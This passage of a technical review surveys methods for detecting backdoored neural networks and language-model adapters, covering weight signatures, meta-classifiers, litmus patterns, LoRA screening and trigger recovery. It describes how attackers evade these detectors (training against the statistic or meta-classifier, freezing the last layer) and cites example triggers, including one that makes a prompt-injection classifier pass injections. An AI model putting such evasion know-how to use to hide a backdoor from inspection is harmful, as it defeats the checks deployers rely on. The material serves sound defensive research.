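The explanation depends on the trigger working on images of every class. If a trigger affects only one kind of traffic sign, as in some of the IARPA tests, the target's row gains features from just one other class, so the outlier should be weaker and the statistic may miss the trojan. Poisoning a smaller share of the data also tended to give a lower Q. In a network that estimates people's ages, the trojan raised the average of the target's row, but that average had started unusually low and the row did not become an outlier. Comparing the network with its clean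 version showed the change, but a buyer would not normally have that version.

An attacker who knows about the test can also train the network to evade it. Fields and colleagues did this by adding a penalty on the gap between the target's average and the overall average. The outlier disappeared, while accuracy fell from 97.6 to 95.8 per cent and attack success rate from 99.1 to 98.3 per cent. The penalty also left many of the target's weights bunched at the same small negative value. This new mark is easy to see in a plot, but an analyst would have to know to look for it.

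### The signature did not carry over to code models

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same outlier in nine language models, including versions of CodeBERT and CodeT5, fine-tuned to judge either whether a piece of code is vulnerable or whether two pieces do the same thing. The trojans' triggers were lines of code with no effect, or renamed variables. Most of the trojans worked well. On the comparison task, for example, attack success rates were above 97 per cent.

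Both tasks have only two classes, so the second-largest average is also the smallest and Q always equals 1. Hussain and colleagues instead plotted the distribution of weights in each row and looked for a rightward shift in the target's curve, but found none. They then froze the pretrained weights and trained only the classifier on top, so that the classifier would have to learn any trojan. For the renamed-variable trigger, the attack still succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, but the plots again showed no major shift.

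Hussain and colleagues suggest that the trojan's effect is spread thinly over the code models' weights because the models are so large, and that these models' triggers are subtler than polygons or filters. Reese and colleagues also say that signatures become statistically insignificant in large networks. But size does not explain the results for the frozen models well, since training could change only the classifier.

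A more likely reason is that the code models don't meet the conditions of the original argument. The features that reach a transformer's last layer usually include negative numbers, and adding such features to a row doesn't necessarily raise its average. With two classes, the triggered examples also come from only one other class. Either way, the signature would depend on the network's design and task rather than being a general mark of poisoning.

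The evidence is limited because a small shift could go unnoticed in a plot. But a second study by Hussain and colleagues, reviewed in *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), reached a similar conclusion. It compared a poisoned CodeBERT with its clean counterpart layer by layer and found no significant differences in the attention weights and biases.

### From one statistic to 62

For image classifiers, hand-built signatures have improved. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, explain why the average weight is not enough. Suppose a trigger changes an image's features from f to f + δ. For the target class t to beat another class j by a margin m, the last layer must satisfy

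(wₜ − wⱼ) · f + (wₜ − wⱼ) · δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) ≥ m,

where w is a class's row of weights and b is its bias, a constant added to its score. If δ is large, training can meet this condition by enlarging wₜ in the direction of δ. If δ is small, training may adjust only a few of the weights in wₜ or raise bₜ instead. In one network whose trigger was a faint pattern blended into the image, the target had the largest bias but no unusual average weight.

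The detector DFBScanner computes 62 indicators from the last layer, including the mean, variance and length of each row, its bias, and its similarity to the other rows. It averages the selected indicators into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the typical list for clean networks. If the two differ too much, it flags the network and names the highest-scoring class as the target. DFBScanner never runs the network, and its fastest version takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

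Yu and colleagues also ran the statistic of Fields and colleagues on their smaller benchmark, with thresholds adjusted for each combination of architecture and dataset:

| Method | Trojaned / clean networks | Trojans detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight (Fields and colleagues) | 1,200 / 210 | 64.08% | 11.43% |
| DFBScanner | 1,200 / 210 | 97.17% | 0.95% |
| DFBScanner | 4,320 / 382 | 97.22% | 4.19% |

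The older statistic failed on vision transformers, which fits the explanation about negative features, but it also failed on small networks for handwritten digits. The false-positive rate in the paper's abstract, 0.95 per cent, comes from two clean networks out of 210. On the larger set, DFBScanner flagged 16 of 382 clean networks. If one network in a thousand had a trojan, about 43 of every 44 alarms would be false at the larger set's rates.

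DFBScanner also needs other networks for comparison. Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 trojaned networks to choose its indicators and thresholds, using the same kinds of attack as in the test. When they left out a random half of the attacks for each combination of architecture and dataset, DFBScanner still detected between 88 and 100 per cent of trojans, depending on the dataset.

They also tried the method without this preparation, by mixing a few trojaned networks into a collection of clean ones and flagging those whose scores differed most from the rest. Over three rounds, it found 104 of 108 trojaned networks, with no more than one false alarm per round. Engler and colleagues found bugs in a similar way, by looking for departures from common practice.

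However, the clean networks in that collection differed mainly in their random starting points, whereas networks on a public sharing site are trained with many recipes. Such differences in training can cause false positives. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a different weight statistic wrongly flagged two clean language models because their learning rate was a quarter of the usual one.

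DFBScanner's more basic weakness is that it reads only the last layer. An attacker can train a clean network, freeze its last layer, and then train the earlier layers on poisoned data. When Yu and colleagues did this, the detection rate fell to 11.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 per cent on traffic signs. The method also lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points and attack success rate by 8 to 9. They conclude that the inspection would have to move to earlier layers.

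### Earlier layers and a second check

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) examine earlier layers by multiplying each class's row in the last layer by the output weights of the first few layers, much as Elhage and colleagues multiplied attention weights by the unembedding. Large entries in the product mean that an early layer writes almost directly to one class's score, a shortcut that a trojan might create. The method flags a network if one class has far more large entries than any other.

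The method easily detected two subtle kinds of trojan, one triggered by a slight warping of the image and the other by a reduction in its colour depth. It often gave borderline results for a third kind, which has a faint trigger that differs from image to image. It failed completely on triggers that cover a fixed patch, although patches are among the easiest triggers for a person to see. This is probably because networks recognise the subtle triggers in earlier layers than they recognise fixed patches, as Karayalçin and colleagues found. They acknowledge that an attacker who controls training could evade the method fairly easily.

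Such signatures miss some trojans and flag some clean networks, but they can also narrow a search. In *Efficient DNN Backdoor Detection Guided by Static Weight Analysis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) use outliers in the weights to pick out suspicious classes, then try to reconstruct a trigger for those classes only. They report accuracy 5 per cent higher than K-Arm, a leading trigger-inversion method, on the IARPA networks. A reconstructed trigger is concrete evidence of a trojan, but finding one requires running the network.

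*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) runs only the network's final classification layers, feeding them random numbers in place of real features and checking whether one class responds unusually strongly. This needs no images, but it is a small test of the network's behaviour, so it falls outside weights-only analysis.

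## Do meta-classifiers and litmus patterns analyse a network without running it?

Two better-known trojan detectors, Meta Neural Trojan Detection and Universal Litmus Patterns, also test a network's behaviour, and they run the whole network rather than only its final layers. People often class them as weight analysis, partly because research on weight-space learning, which tries to predict a network's properties from its weights, also uses learned probes (inputs tuned by an optimiser). *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024), for instance, reviews these probes alongside classifiers that take raw weights.

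Both detectors use a meta-classifier, which takes a whole network, or measurements of it, and classifies the network as clean or trojaned. Here the measurements are the suspect network's outputs on a few chosen inputs.

### Four small networks

Consider some invented networks with two inputs. The first, x₁, measures an ordinary feature of an image, and the second, x₂, is the brightness of one corner pixel, from 0 to 1. Each network has two hidden units and computes a score for the class "bird":

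score = a · max(0, x₁) + c · max(0, x₂).

In a clean network the corner pixel hardly matters, so c is small. An attacker who uses a bright pixel as the trigger makes c large. The analyst runs each network on two litmus inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 1), which differ only in the corner pixel.

| Network | a | c | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
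| Clean B | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Trojaned C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Trojaned D | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

Neither score alone separates clean networks from trojaned ones. A and C tie on the first input, and on the second, the clean network B scores higher than the trojaned network C. A linear rule on both scores does separate them, flagging a network if its second score minus its first exceeds 1.5.

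These inputs were chosen with knowledge of the trigger. The two detectors instead start from random inputs, which an optimiser adjusts using networks already known to be clean or trojaned. If the second input had started at (1, 0.1), the differences would have been 0.02 and 0.05 for the clean networks and 0.3 and 0.4 for the trojaned ones. Raising x₂ widens the gap between the two groups, so optimising the rule's accuracy will push the pixel towards full brightness.

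### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector designed for a buyer who has some clean data but too little to train a good network. The buyer uses the data to train shadow models, which are networks for the same task as the suspect network, some clean and some deliberately trojaned. In the main experiments the buyer held 2 per cent of the training data and the attacker 50 per cent. With so little data, the shadow models averaged only 39 per cent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, against 61 per cent for the clean networks under inspection.

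Since the buyer doesn't know the attacker's trigger, the shadow models have to cover many possibilities. Xu and colleagues call their solution jumbo learning. It draws the settings for each trojan at random from a broad distribution and poisons the training data accordingly. A poisoned example is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α)t + αx),

with the attacker's label in place of the true one. Here x is the original input, t is the trigger pattern, and the mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. The transparency α controls how much of the original shows through. If α is 0, the trigger simply replaces part of the image. If the mask covers the whole image and α is 0.9, the trigger is a faint overlay, and a pixel of brightness 0.2 under a trigger value of 1 becomes 0.28. The program also draws the target label at random, and a poisoning rate between 5 and 50 per cent.

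The next step turns each shadow model fᵢ into a list of numbers by running it on k inputs, called queries, and joining the outputs:

Rᵢ(X) = [fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(x_k)].

Xu and colleagues used ten queries, so a network with ten classes becomes a list of 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, a two-layer network with parameters θ, converts the list into a score. Training chooses the queries X and the parameters together:

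minimise over X and θ: Σᵢ L(META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ),

where bᵢ is 1 for a trojaned shadow model and 0 for a clean one, and the loss L is large when the score disagrees with bᵢ. Because each step from query to score is differentiable, the optimiser can work out how a small change to any pixel of a query would affect the loss. This calculation passes through the weights of the shadow models, which the buyer has, but never needs the weights of the suspect. Tuning the queries matters a good deal: with random queries, AUC fell by as much as 30 percentage points.

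To inspect a suspect network, the buyer runs it on the ten queries and gives the outputs to the meta-classifier. This would work even on a network behind a web service that returned only class probabilities. Text is an exception, because an optimiser can't change a word in small steps. Xu and colleagues instead tuned lists of numbers to insert just after the embedding, so the buyer needs access to that layer.

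A one-class variant uses only clean shadow models and flags any network that looks unlike them. With n clean models, its objective is

minimise over X, θ and ρ: ½ℓ₂(θ) + (1/νn) Σᵢ max(0, ρ − META(Rᵢ(X); θ)) − ρ.

ℓ₂(θ) measures the size of the meta-classifier's weights. The cut-off ρ should lie below the clean models' scores, so each clean model that scores less than ρ adds to the loss. The final −ρ pushes the cut-off up so that it fits closely around the clean models, and the constant ν balances these two pressures. Engler and colleagues used the same principle to find bugs.

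Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models for each of five tasks, and tested the detector on 256 clean networks and 256 trojaned ones for each kind of trigger:

| Task | Trigger | AUC, jumbo | AUC, one-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Patch | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Overlay | 1.00 | 0.50 or less |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Patch | 0.92 | 0.64 |
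| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Overlay | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Spoken commands | Short sound | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Spoken commands | Overlay | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Electricity use | Short interval | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Electricity use | Overlay | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | Added words | 0.89 | 0.50 or less |

The one-class variant did well on electricity records but no better than guessing on film reviews, and Xu and colleagues do not establish why. Training on clean networks alone was evidently not enough for most tasks.

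The jumbo version also detected kinds of trojans that were absent from its shadow models. For five new trigger shapes, such as an apple or a watermark, AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00. It was at least 0.98 on three tasks when the trigger moved images from each class to the next one instead of sending them all to a single class. For trojans that an attacker planted by retraining a finished network, without touching its original training data, AUC was about 0.99 or higher. For trojans that become active only after the buyer fine-tunes the network, it was 0.99 on digits and 0.93 on photographs.

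The detector performed worse on architectures it had not been trained on. Xu and colleagues took six network designs for distinguishing cats from dogs, and tested the detector on each design after training it on the other five. AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, with only 32 test networks per design.

### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, arrived at almost the same method for image classifiers. They optimise M images z₁, …, z_M together with a classifier h:

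minimise over z and h: Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ).

As before, fₙ is a network and cₙ records whether it is trojaned. The classifier h is simpler than that of Xu and colleagues. It applies a linear rule and converts the result into a probability. The penalty R discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. During training, Kolouri and colleagues also switch off random parts of the networks to make the patterns less dependent on one architecture.

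Each trojan affected images of only one class. Kolouri and colleagues drew 20 triggers, used ten to train the patterns, and kept the other ten for the test networks. Across the four datasets, their main experiments took 8,800 networks:

| Dataset | Networks | AUC, 1 pattern | AUC, 5 patterns | AUC, 10 patterns | Best AUC, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,800 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
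| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Traffic signs, VGG design | 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet design | 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Patterns that Kolouri and colleagues optimised on one VGG design still worked on VGG networks of random depth and width. Patterns also transferred between VGG networks and ResNets in both directions, though with some loss of sensitivity. Changing the trigger size hurt detection more. Patterns trained on 7-by-7-pixel triggers detected 5-by-5 triggers with an AUC of 0.83, and those trained on 5-by-5 triggers detected 7-by-7 ones with an AUC of 0.80.

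Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, so a trojaned network is likely to react to some part of it. This may be right for the harder datasets, where random images did little better than guessing. But on MNIST, a single random image gave an AUC of 0.94, so the trojaned digit networks must have differed from the clean ones in some way that could be detected without an image designed to resemble a trigger.

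### A regression suite rather than a linter

Both detectors run the suspect network on about ten concrete inputs, so they are forms of testing rather than static analysis, and belong to the chosen-inputs level of access. In software, they most closely resemble a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that programmers run on every new version to catch faults they have met before. Litmus patterns are also fixed, and were optimised to expose networks already known to be bad.

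An ordinary regression test has a correct answer, but a litmus pattern has no correct traffic-sign label, so the classifier has to learn which combinations of outputs tend to come from trojaned networks. It returns only a score, without an explanation. FindBugs could point to the line that tests a pointer too late, but neither detector identifies the weights that hold the trojan or the trigger that activates it. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) notes that methods that look only at outputs cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms. This limit does not matter if the only question is whether a trojan exists, since two such networks react to the same triggers.

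In exchange, testing avoids a problem with comparing weights. If the toy network D stored its two hidden units in the opposite order, the suspicious 4 would be in a different place, but D's outputs would stay the same. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) and *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) both give this as the reason for using probes. Outputs can also be compared across architectures, because networks for the same task produce lists of the same length however many layers they have.

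A test suite can't rule out faults on inputs that it leaves out. Suppose an attacker takes the clean toy network A and adds the term

40 · [max(0, x₂ − 0.4) − 2 max(0, x₂ − 0.5) + max(0, x₂ − 0.6)].

The term is zero when the pixel is dark or fully bright, and rises to 4 when the pixel is half bright. The new network gives exactly the same scores as A on both litmus inputs, so it passes, but a grey pixel triggers the trojan.

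Adding more litmus inputs wouldn't close the gap completely. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove that for any finite set of inputs, two different networks with three hidden units of this kind can agree on all of them. The title refers to networks built from smooth functions, for which almost any 2q + 1 inputs are enough to tell apart any two networks that compute different functions, where q is the number of parameters. Xu and colleagues used ten inputs with a digit classifier that has about 281,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes. For a smooth network of that size, the theorem would call for about 562,000 inputs.

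A detector only has to sort networks into two groups, which may take far fewer inputs than identifying each one. But the theorem doesn't then support the detector, so the case for it rests on how well it did on earlier examples. Sarangi and colleagues also prove that if two networks like the toy ones agree on enough random inputs, their outputs are probably close on average. This is little protection against a trojan, because triggered inputs are so rare in ordinary data that a network can be wrong on all of them with little effect on the average difference.

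An attacker who has the suite can also train a network to pass it. Xu and colleagues added the meta-classifier's score to the attacker's training loss, and the trojaned networks always escaped detection, while their accuracy and attack success rate fell negligibly. Kolouri and colleagues found the same weakness in their patterns. To counter this, Xu and colleagues give the meta-classifier random parameters, tune only the queries, and keep both secret. This version reached AUCs between 0.76 and 0.97 against attackers who trained their networks to evade a random meta-classifier of their own.

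### Thousands of networks for each task

The suite takes much longer to build than to run. Xu and colleagues needed about 12 seconds to train each shadow model for handwritten digits, so 4,096 of them took around 14 hours on one graphics card. Checking a suspect then took 2.6 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, took 57 seconds per suspect and needed no shadow models. At those speeds, building the suite saves time overall only after roughly 860 suspects. A marketplace that screens many networks for the same task might reach that number, but a company that buys one network will not. Each new task requires new shadow models.

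Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, object that training one good network can take less time than training the shadow models. They estimate that a ResNet50, a much larger network, takes about an hour to train. A customer who has the data and outsources only the training would do better to train the network themselves. The objection applies less to the buyer Xu and colleagues had in mind, who has only 2 per cent of the data and could not train a good network on it, however long the training ran.

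The number of shadow models can be reduced to some extent. Xu and colleagues still got good results on digits and photographs with 128 clean and 128 trojaned models. However, these were small networks that trained in seconds. For a network that takes days to train, even a few hundred shadow models would require a great deal of computation.

### Later tests

Qiu and colleagues reran the published code of Meta Neural Trojan Detection and found that its high AUC did not help a buyer judge an individual network. That requires a threshold, which an AUC does not supply. The code used the median score of the test networks as its threshold, but half of those networks were trojaned, and a buyer has no such collection. When Qiu and colleagues used the median score of the shadow models instead, accuracy was between 49.8 and 52.5 per cent across 20 combinations of meta-classifier, task and trigger, which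 is close to guessing. In one digit experiment, the median was −4.69 for the shadow models and about 16 for the test networks, so nearly every test network, clean or not, was classified as trojaned.

Qiu and colleagues traced the problem to how thoroughly the networks had been trained. The clean CIFAR-10 networks in the original test had been trained for only four passes through their data. When they raised this to eight and left the trojaned networks unchanged, AUC for patch triggers fell from 0.96 to 0.50. The meta-classifier gave higher scores to better-trained networks, whether or not they had a trojan.

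This comparison may have been unfair, since only the clean networks received extra training. But Qiu and colleagues also trained 20 clean and 20 trojaned VGG11 networks for 50 passes each, and AUC was 0.43. When the clean networks received 100 passes, AUC was 0.13, so the detector usually ranked a clean network as more suspicious than a trojaned one. The VGG11 test changed both the architecture and the amount of training, and it used only 40 networks, so we can't tell from it how much each change contributed. The eight-pass test kept the architecture fixed, so it is stronger evidence that the score depends partly on training.

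In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) presented a rival detector and tested Meta Neural Trojan Detection on a wider range of attacks. For each of five image datasets, they used 160 clean networks and 160 trojaned ones, with eight kinds of attack. Meta Neural Trojan Detection averaged 58.1 per cent accuracy when the trigger sent every image to one class, and 23.8 per cent when each class had its own target. Their own detector, given some clean data, averaged 90.7 and 87.5 per cent respectively.

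The 23.8 per cent is odd, because reversing every verdict would have made the detector right three times in four. Xu and colleagues had also reported near-perfect AUCs for a trojan of that type. Six of the nine older detectors in the comparison scored below 50 per cent on that test, so something in the test's design may be responsible. The 58.1 per cent is easier to interpret, and is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding that the method works poorly on networks trained differently from the examples it learned from.

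Mirzaei and colleagues say that Universal Litmus Patterns also does well on known attacks but fails to generalise to new ones, though they report no score for it. Kolouri and colleagues did test on new triggers, and their networks were better trained than the shadow models of Xu and colleagues. But in each of Kolouri and colleagues' main tests, the clean and trojaned networks shared one design and one team's training methods, so the AUCs don't show how well the patterns would work on a downloaded network with an unfamiliar training history.

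## Does reading the weights work for fine-tuned language models?

Developers rarely train a large language model from scratch. They usually fine-tune an existing base model, which is often public. An analyst who has both models can subtract one from the other:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference).

The reference is a trusted model, usually the base model, so the weight difference ΔW contains only what fine-tuning changed. Programmers similarly review software by reading a diff, which lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file, and skipping the old lines they already trust.

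Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights matters because the difference, ΔW, is tiny. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that, in its models, the norm of an ordinary fine-tune's ΔW (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was between 0.06 and 0.11 per cent of the norm of the base weights. The part of such a small change that comes from a trojan would be hard to see in the full weights.

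An analyst can get the weight change ΔW from a LoRA adapter without subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned ones. The developer freezes each base matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the finished model uses W + BA. The adapter file contains B and A, whose product is ΔW. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in a 4,096 by 4,096 base matrix.

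There is also a reason to expect traces of a trigger in ΔW. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that training changes a matrix by a sum of products g hᵀ, one for each position in the training text. Here h is the input that the matrix received at that position, and g is an error signal. Multiplying ΔW by a new input x therefore gives

ΔW x = Σ g (h · x),

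which tends to be large when x resembles the inputs that mattered most in training. In a trojaned model the trigger decides the answer, so it should be one of those inputs.

### Screening adapters

Public hubs host far more adapters than anyone could test by hand, so a quick check of the files would be useful. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They expect a trojan to produce a concentrated update, because a rule such as "when this word appears, write HACKED" is simple and may need only one strong direction. They summarise each update with five statistics, which the table shows for two invented updates with three singular values each.

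| Statistic | Spread-out update (4, 3, 3) | Concentrated update (8, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 4 | 8 |
| Norm | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Concentration: largest value divided by the sum | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Entropy: how evenly the values share the total | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| Kurtosis: how extreme the largest entries of ΔW are | needs the entries | needs the entries |

An adapter can change four matrices in an attention layer: the query, key, value and output projections. Five statistics for each matrix give 20 numbers per adapter, all from a single layer. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter by turning a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability.

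Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), using 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters per model. Each detector then classified 50 new clean and 50 new trojaned adapters from its model without error. Only 1 to 5 per cent of the trojaned adapters' training examples were poisoned.

No single statistic would have done this. The largest singular value and the norm were weak on their own, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. The best single statistic was concentration for Qwen (0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The detectors therefore use more than how concentrated an update is, and an analyst would have to train a new detector for each base model.

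The test also closely resembled the training, since the new trojans used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same poisoning rates. The absence of false alarms on 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6 per cent, which would be far too high for a hub where trojans are rare.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that such a detector can easily lose its calibration. Lelle fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to recognise prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. The trojan made the model call an injection benign whenever the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". With 25 poisoned examples added to the 546 clean ones, the attack always succeeded, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95 per cent.

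Lelle's weight statistic is simpler than the 20 numbers. It takes the norm of each matrix's update, adjusts it for the size of the matrix, and measures how much these norms vary across the adapter. Its AUC was 1.000 on a collection of 34 adapters. But the right threshold depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold Lelle set at rank 16 missed every trojaned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. This is manageable because the adapter's configuration file states its rank, so an analyst can set a threshold for each rank.

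Changing the base model hurt performance more. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.65, and no related statistic exceeded 0.70. Lelle found that the random starting point of training now affected the norms more than the number of poisoned examples did. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC was 0.56. The average norm separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only six, and Lelle chose that statistic after seeing the results.

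The AUC of 0.65 is uncertain because it comes from 19 trojaned adapters and only four clean ones. Each clean adapter is in a quarter of the comparisons, so replacing one could have changed the AUC substantially. The trojans were also lighter, with 15 of the 19 adapters trained on between three and 15 poisoned examples. The upper end of that range is enough for a strong attack on the larger model, but so few examples leave less to find in the weights. Although the statistic did not carry over to the larger model, the result doesn't establish that size was the cause.

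*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to detect trojaned adapters from their weight updates, ΔW, without summarising them first. The input stacks the updates to the query and value projections from every layer. For Llama-2-7B, this stack has 64 matrices and more than a billion entries. The researchers built a collection of 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters, trained the detector on four-fifths of it and tested it on the rest.

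| Base model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 98.3% | 1.000 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 1.000 |
| Llama-2-13B | 99.7% | 1.000 |

These figures are for one poisoned dataset, in which a sentence mentioning Manchester United makes the model write toxic text. Across the other datasets and attacks on Llama-2-7B, accuracy was at least 98.3 per cent. One of those attacks used the under-trained token "SolidGoldMagikarp" as its trigger. Sun and colleagues also tried Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which classifies a model from its outputs. Its accuracy was 88 per cent on a sentiment classifier but 51 per cent, close to chance, on the toxic-text task.

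Weight analysis can thus work on adapters for models with 13 billion parameters, although the IARPA programme found it much less effective on large models. The results probably differ because Sun and colleagues had a large labelled collection and tested the detector on adapters made by the same process as those it was trained on. They report that it also recognises attacks missing from its training set, but an adapter from an unknown developer may differ in many other ways, such as its learning rate, data and length of training.

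### Naming a word of the trigger

A high score from a screening tool doesn't identify the trigger, so confirming the trojan remains difficult. The preprint *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, by the independent researcher Snigdha Chandan Khilar, describes a method that returns part of the trigger.

Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities. When a user adds a wrong guess, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito", a clean model still answers "Lima". A trojaned model does too, unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user's guess.

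The method looks for tokens to which the fine-tuned matrices have become unusually sensitive:

1. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, each placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year". For each token k, record the average input x(k) that each layer receives.
2. For each layer in the early part of the network, take the matrices through which attention reads its input, and separately those through which the MLP does. Each group is a site. At each site, compute the token's salience, s(k) = (1/m) Σ ‖ΔWⱼ x(k)‖, where the sum runs over the site's m matrices.
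3. Do the same for pairs of clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and find the average μ(k) and standard deviation d(k) of each token's salience.
4. Convert the suspect's salience into a standard score, z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k).
5. Give each token its highest score at any site, discard punctuation and short fragments, and return the token at the top.

The method first runs the base model because a token's embedding is only the input to the first layer, and each layer then changes the numbers that represent the token. The analyst can then multiply each ΔW by the kind of input its layer really receives. Running the base model on a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the analyst can reuse the results for every later suspect with the same base. The analyst never runs the suspect, so this is still weights-only analysis.

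The standard score does most of the work. Any fine-tune of a given base model tends to amplify the same directions, and the raw saliences of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Invented numbers show the effect:

| Token | Salience in the suspect | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 8 |

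"The" ranks above "ledger" by raw salience, but it would in any fine-tune, and only the score for "ledger" is unusual. In a comparison on three trojaned models, the method found every trigger with the standard score and none without it. The analyst needs a reference and at least five clean fine-tunes to estimate the averages, though the fine-tunes can come from a different task.

In the "Quartz ledger:" model, the tokenizer splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An analyst could then try prompts that contain the word and look for odd behaviour.

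Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. It identified a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojaned models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar left out of the count because they had learned the task poorly. The 14 models share only six different trigger phrases, and Khilar had already used two of these to help choose which layers to read.

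The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which were paired with honest answers. A method that only detected unusual openings could have returned "tally" or "Basalt" instead. The result is therefore good evidence that the weights encode the difference between a phrase that changes the answer and one that doesn't.

The highest score can also be used to test whether a model is trojaned. This test gave two false alarms on clean models trained with a lower learning rate. When Khilar rescaled each ΔW to the typical size of a clean model's ΔW, both false alarms disappeared, and the test still flagged every trojaned model in that run.

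Deleting the recovered token from prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100 to 5 per cent across six earlier test models, without any change to the weights. Further fine-tuning on clean data, which developers commonly try, left the rate at 99 per cent in a larger set of 17 models.

The evidence is narrow. No model in the main count has more than 0.4 billion parameters, and the task is synthetic, with one kind of planted behaviour. The trigger appeared in 12.5 per cent of the training prompts, a much larger share than in the adapter tests of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. In an earlier trial on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, raw salience ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th, and Khilar never ran the full method at that size. The work has one author and includes no independent replication. Attackers who knew the method could also defeat it, in some cases without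 weakening the trojan.

The method detects weight changes left by training on the trigger. These changes are correlated with the trojan, but it can work without them, and they can remain after it stops working. Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its value in the base model, and the attack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time. In another model, the trojan no longer worked at all, yet the method still ranked its trigger first. Lelle saw a milder mismatch in adapters, where the matrices whose updates grew most were not the ones with the strongest causal effect on the trojan.

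A null-pointer warning differs in this respect, because correcting the reported line removes the fault. Khilar's method is more useful as a source of leads, which an analyst can check by running the model.

### Watching a model as it runs

ΔW can also be used to decide what to monitor in a deployed model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compute the singular values of ΔW for the two matrices in each layer whose outputs are added to the numbers passed between layers. They keep the 20 strongest output directions for each matrix, or 40 per layer, assuming that new behaviour will use them.

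While the model runs, a monitor measures how closely the activations at each token align with each direction, and records the lowest and highest values seen so far. It flags an input whose value falls outside this range, then widens the range to include it. For example, if a direction has always had values between −0.10 and 0.15, the monitor flags a value of 0.40.

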